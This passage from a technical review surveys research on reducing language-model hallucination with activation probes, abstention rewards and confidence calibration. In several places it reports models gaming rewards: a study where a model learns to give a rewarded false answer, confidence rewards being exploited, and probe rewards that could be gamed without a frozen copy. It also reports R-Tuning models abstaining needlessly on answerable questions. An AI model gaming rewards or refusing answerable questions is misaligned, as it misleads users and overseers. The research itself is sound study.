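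During training, all four probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the text. The model being trained can therefore increase its reward only by changing what it writes. If the probes read its own activations, it could increase its reward by changing those activations while still writing false claims.

The main result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations, comes from the trained model used with the probes. At each flagged claim, the model wrote 32 candidate passages and the probes helped choose one. The table breaks the reduction into its parts, averaged over three runs.

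| Condition | False claims per answer | Further reduction, as a share of the original 17.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model on its own | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model with corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35% |
| The same, counting the claims that these passages repair or spoil | 7.4 | 12.5% |

The largest part of the reduction comes from the effect of inserted corrections on later text. Once an answer contains a correction, the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of it, partly because it no longer builds on the original error. Most of this effect does not depend on the training. According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account on the company's website, inserting corrections into the original model's answers produced a reduction of 24.9%.

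Only the 10% reduction shows what the model does without help from the probes. The trained model still makes about 63 checkable claims per answer, as many as before, so the reduction does not come from making fewer claims. The training produced it indirectly, since the reward scored only the retractions and corrections, not the original answers. In the one run that Prasad and colleagues evaluated, a model fine-tuned instead on the labelled examples used for the reward probes made as many false claims on its own as the original model.

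### Whether the trained model uses the signal

The probes for false claims worked almost as well after training as before. They caught 62% of false claims in the original model's answers. The same probes caught 61% when run on the trained model's activations, with about the same number of false alarms per answer.

The probes that score corrections and retractions are a harder test, because training optimised against them. The researchers used these probes to choose the best of 32 passages. When the probes read the trained model's activations, the chosen passages corrected 22.9% of the flagged errors and successfully retracted 32.4%. When they read the original model's activations, the figures were 22.7% and 32.7%. Training evidently changed the model's behaviour but left these representations largely unchanged. The frozen copy helps explain this, since changing the representations would have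 earned no reward.

But the original model also had a signal that probes could read, and it still wrote false claims. It could not use all of that signal even when judging its own work. When Gemma rated 256 of its own candidate passages from 1 to 10, the passages chosen this way dealt successfully with about 22% of flagged errors, compared with about 34% when the probes chose from the same candidates. Goodfire suggests several reasons why a model might not use such a signal. Earlier post-training may have rewarded fluent invention, or the model may not treat the task as one that requires accurate recall. The mechanism that checks a fact may also be poorly connected to the one that writes the claim. If this last explanation is right, rerouting would fix the problem.

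The counts of false claims give a slight hint of rerouting. False claims that the probes could catch fell by 12%, from 10.9 to 9.6 per answer, while those they missed fell by 7%, from 6.6 to 6.2. We would expect this difference if training had connected the signal to the model's writing a little. The trained model's token probabilities also differed from the original's by 10–20% more on false claims than on true ones, which fits this explanation, though the gap varied a lot between runs.

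A crude rule could produce both patterns. If the probes are good at detecting invented legal citations, for example, a model that became more cautious with all citations would lose more of the errors the probes detect than of those they miss. The probes' stability doesn't show that the model recognises its own errors either. Like the classifiers that Seo and colleagues criticised, a probe may have learned which kinds of claim Gemma tends to get wrong. Probes can still read the kind of claim after training, so such a probe would keep working whether or not the model had any signal of its own errors.

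The trained model still leaves most of the signal unused. If it avoided every claim that the probes flag, it would make about 6 false claims per answer instead of 15.8.

The model's response to false alarms is further evidence that training did not teach it to recognise its own hallucinations. Before training, when the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the model left the claim intact in 29% to 44% of cases. After training, it did so in about 0.1% or fewer. These cases are hard, because the probes select claims that look false in the model's internal activations. But the change also follows from the reward scheme, under which the model earned nothing for maintaining a claim. It had learned to withdraw or rewrite whatever the probes flagged, and no longer judged for itself whether the flag was right.

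The results therefore favour an output-only change, possibly with a small amount of rerouting. To measure how much rerouting occurred, researchers would have to steer the trained model along the direction that the probes read and count the false claims in its ordinary answers. Prasad and colleagues' main tests of the trained model do not include this experiment.

### What an old probe cannot detect

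A probe fitted before training can score the same afterwards even if training has formed a new representation. Suppose each list of activations in the toy case had a third number, which is 0 for every answer before training. Training changes it to 1 for false answers and leaves it at 0 for true ones, while the first two numbers stay the same. The old probe uses only the first two numbers, so its AUROC is still 0.83. A new probe fitted to the trained model would use the third number and reach 1.0.

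The opposite mistake is also possible, because a probe trained before post-training can fail when the signal has only moved. Comparing it with a new probe trained on the post-trained model helps show whether the signal has moved or disappeared.

| Old probe on the trained model | Fresh probe on the trained model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works as before | No better than the old one | The old signal remains, with no readable addition |
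| Works as before | Clearly better | Training has added something readable |
| Fails | Works | The signal has moved, or a new one has replaced it |
| Fails | Fails | The signal has gone, or these probes can't read it |

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) made this comparison on logic puzzles in *Honesty Is a Race*. They gave a model with 3 billion weights a set of facts and rules and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. The model received a fixed reward b for answering "derivable", even without a valid proof. It received a reward r for answering "underivable", but only if it also correctly listed everything that does follow. If the model produces a correct list with probability p, then on an underivable puzzle the false answer "derivable" earns more reward on average whenever b is greater than p × r.

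When the reward favoured the false answer strongly enough, the model learned to give it. Before training, the model answered "underivable" on 99% of the puzzles that had no derivable answer, but ten of the trained models did so on 1% or less. A probe fitted to the original model, with its cut-off unchanged, classified only 51% to 73% of puzzles correctly in these ten models, where guessing would give 50%. New probes fitted to the trained models classified at least 97.5% correctly.

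The old probe still largely separated derivable puzzles from underivable ones, and its AUROC remained between 0.92 and 0.99. Training had raised its scores for underivable puzzles, pushing many of them past the cut-off, but most still scored below the derivable ones.

This is the clearest example among these studies of training that changed only a model's outputs. The model's activations still separated the two kinds of puzzle, but its answers no longer followed the difference. Rewarding outputs can therefore disconnect an internal signal from a model's answers as well as connect it to them. However, the experiment concerned whether a logical conclusion was true, and its reward was designed so that it could favour a false answer, whereas training for factual accuracy normally penalises false answers.

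Fresh probes can mislead too. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that after five models were fine-tuned to give wrong answers, fresh probes separated honest from dishonest conditions much better than before, with the AUROC rising by between 0.16 and 0.28. According to the paper, this need not mean a stronger representation of honesty. Fine-tuning may itself change the activations in a way that a probe can learn to detect. Training a model to abstain raises the same problem, because a fresh probe may detect that the model is about to write "I don't know" rather than why.

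*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) fitted probes to activations from 2,000 confident correct answers and 2,000 confident hallucinations. In the middle layers, the probes separated the two with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.81 in every model tested. The paper concludes that standard DPO, a form of preference training, does not erase the information that distinguishes them.

No published study appears to have fitted fresh probes to the same model before and after training aimed at factual accuracy. The closest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who fitted classifiers to post-trained models and found that they also worked on the base versions. Post-training could still have added a further signal.

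Another way to look for new representations is to build a shared dictionary of directions for two models and see which entries belong to only one of them. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) does this for a base model and its chat version. It describes some of the chat-specific entries as detecting false information from the user, missing information in a request, and "knowledge boundaries", where the model has no access to the information it needs. These may be new representations, and the last is close to a signal of ignorance. But detecting a user's false statement is different from detecting the model's own hallucination, and a model that can detect that it lacks access to today's weather may still be unable to tell that it has invented a birthday.

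## What models learn when abstention and hedging are rewarded

Few researchers have studied the internals of models trained to abstain, so most of the evidence is behavioural. Such evidence can count against recognition but can't establish it alone. If a model has learned to recognise its errors, it should be more cautious when it is more likely to be wrong, even when the topic changes.

### Labels taken from the model's own failures

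Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, made an early attempt to match the doubt expressed in training examples to what the model knew. They had a pretrained model answer each training question once. In the training examples, they added "I am sure" after the correct answer if the model's answer had matched it, and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. They fine-tuned the model on these examples and compared it with a copy fine-tuned without the added words.

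Average precision is calculated by ranking a model's answers from most to least confident, finding the share of answers correct so far at each correct answer, and averaging those shares. The five answers in the toy table, ranked true, true, false, true, false, would score (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or 0.92. On ParaRel topics left out of training, the method raised the average precision of a 13-billion-weight model from 0.64 to 0.77 but lowered that of a 7-billion-weight model from 0.78 to 0.75. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so it is an imperfect measure of how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

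The most striking result was that the 7-billion-weight model refused 95% of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, compared with 35% for the copy. But Seo and colleagues pointed out that a model can spot this dataset's unanswerable questions without any self-knowledge. GPT-3.5, a different model, gave more varied answers to the ParaRel questions labelled "unsure" than to those labelled "sure", so a rule such as "be unsure about hard questions", which needs no self-knowledge, would also have fitted many of the training examples.

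Two later studies trained their own versions of R-Tuning for comparison and found that it made the models far too cautious. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), a small Llama model trained this way expressed ignorance on 87% of SelfAware's answerable questions and only 78% of the unanswerable ones. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on factual questions and then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It abstained on 91% of them and got 2% right, whereas the original model got 83% right. The caution carried over to mathematics, but it no longer had much to do with the model's chance of error.

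A single attempt is a noisy measure of what a model knows. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* proposes knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, which uses five attempts per question. The knowledge score s is the share of these that another model judges correct, and each training example then counts in proportion to

weight = (5s + 1)/6

A fact the model always gets right has a weight of 1, and one it never gets right has a weight of 1/6. In the second case, the researchers also add a special "I don't know" marker after the correct answer. The trained model therefore still answers every question, and the marker works as a hedge.

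The table compares this method with R-Tuning on new questions from the three datasets used for training. The AUROC treats the marker as a yes-or-no signal and can be calculated from the two percentages before it.

| Questions | Method | False answers marked | Correct answers marked | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (HaluEval) | R-Tuning | 90% | 50% | 0.70 |
| General (HaluEval) | Knowledge-weighted | 56% | 11% | 0.72 |
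| Medical (MedQA) | R-Tuning | 90% | 75% | 0.57 |
| Medical (MedQA) | Knowledge-weighted | 51% | 22% | 0.65 |
| Science (SciQ) | R-Tuning | 74% | 44% | 0.65 |
| Science (SciQ) | Knowledge-weighted | 22% | 4% | 0.59 |

Knowledge weighting greatly reduces needless doubt with little loss of accuracy. On HaluEval, the model answered 29.8% of questions correctly, compared with 31.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it also marked far fewer false answers as doubtful, and its AUROC was higher than R-Tuning's on two datasets and lower on the third. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from a stricter cut-off for expressing doubt, and less of it from getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A yes-or-no marker gives only a rough AUROC, so small differences mean little.

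The reduction in needless doubt carried over to new datasets. On two of them, the knowledge-weighted model marked 17% to 20% of its correct answers as uncertain, compared with 71% to 73% for R-Tuning. On SelfAware, it marked 42% of answerable questions and 16% of unanswerable ones. This may be partly because some of the unanswerable questions ask about preferences, where a marker that responds to missing facts would not be expected to appear.

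The marker worked better at the end of an answer than at the beginning. Training a model to put the marker first raised the share of correct HaluEval answers it wrongly marked from 11% to 27%. A model that puts the marker first has to decide from the question alone, without a written answer to use as evidence.

### A penalty for false answers

Wei and colleagues' main method, TruthRL, needs no labels for what the model knows. It uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer. Answering therefore earns more on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%.

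The reward itself ignores what the model knows, but the training procedure does not. The model answers each question several times, and the training program compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group of n attempts contains c correct and f false answers. Its average reward is (c − f)/n, so an abstention, which scores 0, is above average only if false answers outnumber correct ones. Training therefore encourages abstention on questions the model usually gets wrong when it answers, and discourages it on questions the model usually gets right.

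With a two-way reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, every response in a group of false answers and abstentions would score −1. Every advantage would then be zero, so the model would not learn from that group to abstain rather than make up an answer.

This comparison between attempts may explain why adding knowledge labels did not improve TruthRL. Wei and colleagues had the model try each training question 256 times, labelled the question as beyond its knowledge if every attempt failed, and gave an extra reward for abstaining on those questions. Averaged over four datasets, false answers stayed at about 19%, and correct ones fell from 44% to 42%. But with the two-way reward, the same labels reduced false answers from 48% to 38%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fixed labels go out of date as training changes what the model knows. The comparison between attempts uses the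 model's latest answers, so it keeps up with those changes.

The models were trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and the other three datasets were used only for testing. The table gives the percentages of questions that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered correctly and incorrectly without access to documents. It abstained on the rest.

| Questions | Original model, correct / false | Two-way reward, correct / false | Three-way reward, correct / false |
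|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 40.1 / 44.5 | 42.8 / 57.2 | 38.7 / 16.3 |
| Natural Questions | 43.9 / 49.2 | 47.4 / 52.6 | 43.8 / 30.9 |
| HotpotQA | 34.0 / 53.9 | 40.2 / 59.8 | 33.2 / 18.9 |
| MuSiQue | 10.5 / 64.7 | 16.4 / 83.6 | 8.2 / 16.0 |

The model trained with the two-way reward never abstained, so it is a rough baseline for what a trained model could get right by always answering. Compared with it, the model trained with the three-way reward gave 72% fewer false answers on CRAG and only 10% fewer correct ones. This caution carried over to Natural Questions (41% fewer false answers and 8% fewer correct ones) and HotpotQA (68% and 17%). The model was much less selective on MuSiQue, where it gave 81% fewer false answers but also half as many correct ones.

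Abstention carried over to mathematics with R-Tuning but not with TruthRL. On GSM8K, the TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% of problems and solved 84.6%, slightly more than the original model solved.

Wei and colleagues also tested more directly whether the model's caution follows its chance of error, by varying the reward for abstaining, s, on CRAG questions with retrieved documents. Answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + s)/2, so rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% removed 6.1 correct and 3.6 false answers per 100 questions. If the model's caution followed its chance of error, 50% to 75% of the removed answers should have been correct, and 63% were. Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% removed 1.1 correct and 7.5 false answers. Only 13% of these were correct, which is below the 25% threshold,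 so the model trained at that threshold had been answering some questions it should have declined.

These results are much better than R-Tuning's. They show that a simple reward can make a model more cautious on the kinds of factual question it is more likely to get wrong, but not that the model recognises individual errors. A sufficiently detailed rule about types of question could produce the same percentages, and Wei and colleagues did not steer the model or read its activations to check whether it was using one.

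Cheang and colleagues' refusal training caught 82% of new unassociated hallucinations but only 33% of associated ones. Comparing attempts would penalise associated hallucinations too, but it doesn't remove the obstacle that limited that training, because the model would still need some sign of these errors to avoid them on new questions.

### More knowledge, more abstention or better separation

A fall in false answers can come from knowing more, abstaining more or choosing better when to abstain. With retrieved documents, TruthRL reduced Llama's false answers on CRAG from 43.5% to 19.4%. Correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6% and abstentions from 7.7% to 24.0%. So about a third of the fall came from additional correct answers, probably through better use of the documents, and two-thirds from additional abstentions. Without documents, correct answers fell slightly, so the whole improvement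 came from abstention.

In OpenAI's comparison on SimpleQA, o4-mini gave false answers to 75% of questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini to 26%. The newer model did not get more questions right, so more knowledge can't explain the difference. It abstained mainly on questions that it would have got wrong. If o4-mini had abstained at random on the same share of questions, it would have given about 12% correct answers and 36% false ones, whereas the newer model gave 22% correct answers.

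### Rewards for stated confidence

A model that must either answer or abstain reveals only which side of a threshold it is on. Researchers can ask for more by having the model state a probability and rewarding its accuracy. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use

reward = v − (q − v)²

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a false one, and q is the model's stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for weather forecasts and other probabilities. If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

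p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p, and that maximum is p². A model with a 60% chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it claims certainty. Because p² rises with p, the model also earns more on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

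Some other penalties lack this last property. A logarithmic penalty also favours honest confidence, but a model with a 30% chance of being right would score about −0.31 on average by reporting that chance, and 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit badly designed confidence rewards on practical datasets.

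The Brier reward is also closely connected to abstention thresholds. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward for stated confidence by averaging the reward for answering or abstaining over every possible threshold. If all thresholds are equally common, the result is Damani and colleagues' formula. Training with the Brier reward therefore resembles training for every penalty at once.

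In principle, this leaves more to gain from recognising individual errors. In the worked example, a model that answers all 100 questions and always states 55% confidence scores 30.25. The crude rule, which states 90% for famous subjects and 20% for obscure ones, scores 42.5, and a perfect recogniser scores 55. The crude rule achieves about half of the possible gain, compared with 81% when each false answer carried a penalty of 3.

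Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with several paragraphs of text. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. For comparison, they trained the same model by rewarding only correct answers, and tried several ways of getting a confidence score from it. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. Each cell gives the HotpotQA result, then the average over six other datasets.

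| Source of confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.72 / 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, linear probe | 0.10 / 0.38 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier model | 0.07 / 0.24 | 0.66 / 0.58 |
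| Calibration reward, stated | 0.03 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.68 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and hardly affected accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0% under the correctness reward). Discrimination improved less. The stated confidence ranked HotpotQA answers slightly less well than the token probabilities of the model trained for correctness alone. Training may therefore have rerouted a signal the model already had into its stated confidence.

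But stated confidence had the highest AUROC on the other six datasets. Damani and colleagues suggest that the model may assess its answer using the same internal representations that produced it, but they did not test this. The linear probe's low score isn't evidence that training created a new representation, because they fitted the probe to the final layer of a different model, and earlier studies found the clearest signals in middle layers.

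The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, which gave it a chance to work out something its first answer did not express. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 elsewhere. The model trained for correctness had errors of 0.34 and 0.39 even when it wrote one, so the reward mattered more than the analysis.

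The result is limited evidence that the model recognises its own hallucinations. The training questions taught it to notice when a paragraph was missing, which is easier than noticing that it doesn't remember a fact. On new datasets, it still sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true. When it was trained on mathematics instead, its average AUROC on other subjects was only 0.60.

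### Hedges that follow the model's own variation

All these methods need an answer key. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) remove that need with Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which takes its labels from how much a model's answers vary. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and gave each answer a hedge based on how many of the other nine contradicted it. The hedge was "certain" if at least 90% of the others were consistent with the answer, "likely" if 55% to 70% were, and "unlikely" if 20% to 30% were. Another model worked the hedge into the sentence, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the results.

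Before training, one model, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, answered a question about the film *Two of Us* by stating flatly that Bruce Beresford directed it. After training, it said it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley was the director, and in further samples it named other people, also with strong doubt.

Before training, the OLMo model scored 0.52 on the faithfulness scale, or 0.58 when prompted to express uncertainty. A score of 0.5 means that wording is unrelated to confidence. Training raised the score to 0.78 on PopQA, and the improvement carried over to Natural Questions (0.76) and TriviaQA (0.77). The share of correct answers fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points, and the range of answers the model gave hardly changed.

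A model that hedges appropriately in a single answer has to predict how much its other answers would vary. Success on three datasets suggests that the model has some signal of this variation and that training connected the signal to its wording, which would be partial rerouting. But confident false answers remain, as Eikema and colleagues acknowledge. If the original model gives the same wrong birthday ten times, the training label for that date will be "certain".

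### Training text chosen by a probe

Researchers can also change what a model learns to assert, instead of teaching it to express doubt. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares several kinds of training text for this purpose. In the main method, a model wrote ten texts about each subject, and another model split them into claims. A probe on the first model's activations selected the claims that seemed true, and a third model combined them into new training texts. If no claims were left, the training text was a refusal.

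The researchers call the probe's outputs the model's "beliefs". They fitted the probe on a separate set of subjects, using labels from a program that checked claims against Wikipedia. The table shows the results for biographies written by Mistral 7B. Because shorter texts tend to be more accurate, the researchers limited all the training texts to the same number of claims.

| Training text | Claims that Wikipedia supports | Claims per answer | Abstentions |
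|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Model's own text, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own text, claims that Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own text, claims that the probe accepts | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Training on claims that the probe accepted worked better than training on claims that Wikipedia supported, even though the probe accepted more false ones. This is probably because some true claims were unfamiliar to the model, and training on them taught it to assert things it didn't know. Training on Wikipedia text, which contains many unfamiliar claims, worked little better than training on the model's own text with claims kept at random.

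Much of the improvement came from saying less. Choosing which claims to keep at random produced about half the gain over the original model. Training with the probe reduced the number of supported claims per answer from 19 to roughly 8. Claims that only the probe accepted were also generally shorter and less detailed than those that only the Wikipedia check accepted, so the model may have learned to prefer vague statements that are hard to get wrong.

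The results on new topics are consistent with this. Mistral models trained on plot summaries or medical terms still made more accurate claims about people than the original model. But after training on plots, the probe's advantage over the Wikipedia check was only 0.7 percentage points, and 44.5% of the answers were abstentions. As with Goodfire's feature rewards, a probe can help choose what a model is trained to do without the model learning to use the probe's signal.

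### False claims that models learn from their own reasoning

Training a model on its own text can also go wrong, because the text includes the model's mistakes. Models trained to reason often write out several possibilities and reject some before answering. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026, *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*) tested what happens to false claims in that reasoning when the final answer is right and earns a reward. In their example, a model places Mount Everest in Arizona, corrects itself and answers the question correctly.

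They trained six openly available models, with 4 to 30 billion weights, on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and QuALITY. QuALITY tests knowledge of particular stories and articles, which the models first learned through additional pretraining. The reward depended only on the final answer, and between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false claim.

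The researchers took false claims from responses with correct final answers, and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false claim and three other options. They gave these questions to saved copies of the model from different points in training, and measured

memorisation = average recall after the reward − recall just before it

Recall here means choosing the model's earlier false claim. The controls were false claims from the models' reasoning on questions never used for training.

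| Dataset | Claims from rewarded responses | Claims from held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | +5.66 | +0.47 |
| TriviaQA | +4.01 | −0.13 |
| Average | +4.83 | +0.17 |

The figures are in percentage points. Recall of rewarded false claims rose in all six models on both datasets, while recall of the control claims hardly changed, so general changes in the model's confidence during training can't explain the effect. The probability of writing the false claim in reply to the original question also rose, which matters because choosing a claim from a list doesn't show that a model would produce it in ordinary conversation.

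Retracting a claim made almost no difference. On TriviaQA, the average increase was about 3.8 points for false claims that the model had retracted and 3.9 for those it had not. The two differed by no more than 0.18 points in any model.

The reason lies in how training assigns credit. The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts:

log P(false claim | question) + log P(retraction | question, false claim) + log P(answer | everything before it)

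A positive advantage raises all of these terms. The first makes the false claim more likely, and the second makes the retraction more likely, but only after the model has written the false claim. The reward doesn't distinguish sentences that helped from sentences the model had to overcome. When the model is later asked about the claim directly, it is more likely to choose it, without the retraction that corrected it in the original reasoning.

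The effect was strongest on hard questions. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a false one, the advantage of a correct response in a group with c correct and f false answers is √(f/c). In a group of eight, that is about 2.6 if only one response is correct and about 0.4 if seven are. A lucky correct answer to a hard question therefore reinforces everything in the response, including its false claims, about seven times as much as a correct answer to an easy one.

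The models also rejected these claims less often. Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of the wrong options with "None of the above", which was then the right choice. After the reward, the models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often on average, with falls ranging from 4 to 18 points. Control claims showed no consistent change. Choosing this option is only a rough substitute for abstaining in a normal answer, but the direction of the change is worrying because the models became less likely to reject a claim as a result of having once made it.

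Models kept their earlier false claims through a second training pass over the questions, and a penalty for moving too far from the original model reduced memorisation by only 0.52 points.

Atmakuru and Goyal rewarded correct final answers and gave no credit for abstaining, so their experiment does not show that training against hallucination has this effect. But TruthRL and the calibration reward from Damani and colleagues also give each response a single score, so they could strengthen false claims in the reasoning in the same way. Scoring every sentence would address the problem directly but require far more resources. It could also discourage models from proposing ideas and then rejecting them, a habit that helps them solve mathematics and programming problems.

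## Training a model to judge and report its own errors

Rewards for abstention, hedging and stated confidence shape the reply a user reads. Researchers can also train a model to judge whether an answer it has already written is false. This task depends directly on separating true answers from false ones, so training on it should favour an internal signal of error more strongly than those rewards do. However, a model can still score fairly well by using the crude rule.

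### Frozen probes and adapted weights

A probe on a frozen model can use only what the activations already contain. If training also adjusts the model's weights, the improvement over the frozen probe shows what training can add. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, made this comparison on three small open models and their chat versions. They graded about 20,000 of the models' answers and trained three kinds of judge:

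1. A small neural network reads the frozen model's last layer after the model has processed the question and the proposed answer.
2. The same network reads the last layer, but training also adjusts low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small matrices added to the model's weights.
3. The adapted model itself replies "yes" or "no" to a prompt asking whether the answer is correct.

On multiple-choice questions, the frozen probe beat simpler methods. When the models had to write their own answers, good results required adapting the weights, and putting the judgement into words also helped. A judge that did this but was trained only on multiple-choice questions did better on open-ended questions than a frozen probe trained on open-ended ones. About 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful as 20,000. A thousand examples are too few to teach a model the facts of the 57 subjects in the test, so the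 judges must have relied mostly on knowledge from pretraining.

Adapting the weights also helps with longer answers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained detectors for invented names, dates and citations in answers of several paragraphs. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, labelled each entity as supported or not. When the researchers planted 904 errors in accurate text, Claude caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

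The frozen detector was a linear probe on a layer near the end of the model. The adapted one added LoRA to the layers before it. The table gives the AUROC of each, frozen first and adapted second.

| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.85 / 0.89 | 0.87 / 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.98 |
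| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.86 / 0.88 |

On LongFact, adapting the weights closed just over a quarter of the gap between the frozen probe's score and a perfect score. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, the adapted detector for the larger model caught 72% of the invented ones, compared with 65% for the frozen probe. The improvement also held on HealthBench and MATH, which the detectors were not trained on.

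Training can therefore improve the representation at the layer the detector uses, but this does not show that training forms a new representation. Suppose, in the toy case, that a middle layer holds (3, 1) for true answers and (1, 3) for false ones, while the last layer holds (2, 2) for both. A frozen probe on the last layer would have an AUROC of 0.5. An adapter that carried the difference forward would raise it to 1.0, using only information the model already had. Both studies' frozen probes used a single late layer, although earlier work found the clearest signals in the middle of the network. To rule out that training only carried existing information forward, researchers would have to show that no probe on any layer of the original model could match the adapted detector.

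### What the judges learn

Kapoor and colleagues considered two explanations for their judges' success. A judge might assess whether an answer fits its question, or it might learn which topics often lead to errors. They compared the second to predicting a multilingual friend's mistakes from a spreadsheet of her error rate in each language, without understanding any of the languages.

To separate what the judges learned from the question and from the answer, they kept each question and its "correct" or "incorrect" label but replaced the model's answer with a wrong one. A judge trained on this data can learn only from the questions. It did about as well as the frozen probe, so the probe may have added little to what the question reveals, a concern Seo and colleagues later raised about such probes. It did much worse than the adapted judge trained on the real answers, which had therefore learned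 something about the answers too.

A model that learns to predict its own errors does not necessarily draw on self-knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B predicted Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama 2 7B did. Obeso and colleagues also tested each detector on other models' answers by running the text through the detector's own model. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the detector's own answers. Larger models made better detectors, and every detector did better on the answers of smaller models, probably because a larger model may state true facts that a smaller one cannot check.

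These judges behave more like fact-checkers than like observers of their own uncertainty. The four tests of recognition don't require a model to have better access to its errors than an outsider has. But a fact-checker that shares the answering model's knowledge also shares its mistaken associations. If Llama links Barack Obama to Chicago strongly enough to name it as his birthplace, a judge built from Llama may accept the answer. Neither study sorted errors by whether they came from an association, but Obeso and colleagues point out that many false claims state a wrong relationship between real entities, so they contain no invented entity to detect.

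### Better detection with the same writing

Obeso and colleagues also measured whether learning to detect errors changed what the model wrote. They trained some adapters with a penalty for changing its output:

total loss = (1 − λ) × detection loss + λ × KL divergence from the original model

The KL divergence measures how far the adapted model's probabilities for the next token have moved from the original model's. Without the penalty, the average divergence was 0.105, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. With the penalty at λ = 0.5, the divergence was 0.005 and accuracy was 71.2%. The detector's AUROC on LongFact hardly changed, at 0.89.

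Training made the signal of error clearer at the layer the detector reads, but the model still wrote nearly the same text, including the false claims. This is almost the reverse of a change that affects only the output. It shows that a model can learn to detect errors without learning to avoid them.

With a weaker penalty and a detector on the final layer, the researchers saw some changes in the writing. The original Llama 3.3 70B named the wrong referee for a match without any sign of doubt. The adapted version also named the wrong referee, but added that it could not confirm this. The adapted Llama 3.1 8B cited studies of collagen for arthritis, then wrote in the reference list that it couldn't find them. Obeso and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, and they saw it only when the detector read the final layer. The model computes its next-token probabilities directly from that layer,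 so training that changes it can easily affect the wording. The examples might show rerouting or just a general shift towards caution.

A developer can also have an external program, rather than the model, act on the signal. In one experiment, a program stopped Llama 3.3 70B and replaced its answer with an abstention whenever the detector's score for any token passed 0.5. On SimpleQA, false answers fell from about 55 to 9 per 100 questions, and correct ones from about 21 to 10. The method made the model's answers much more reliable, but it also removed more than half of the correct ones.

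Getting the models to report the signal in words was harder. Obeso and colleagues asked them whether individual sentences from their earlier replies contained a hallucination. The models' judgments had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.89 on short TriviaQA answers, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on sentences from long answers. Fine-tuning adapters to make the models answer this question correctly improved the results only slightly, although adapters trained for a detector had worked well.

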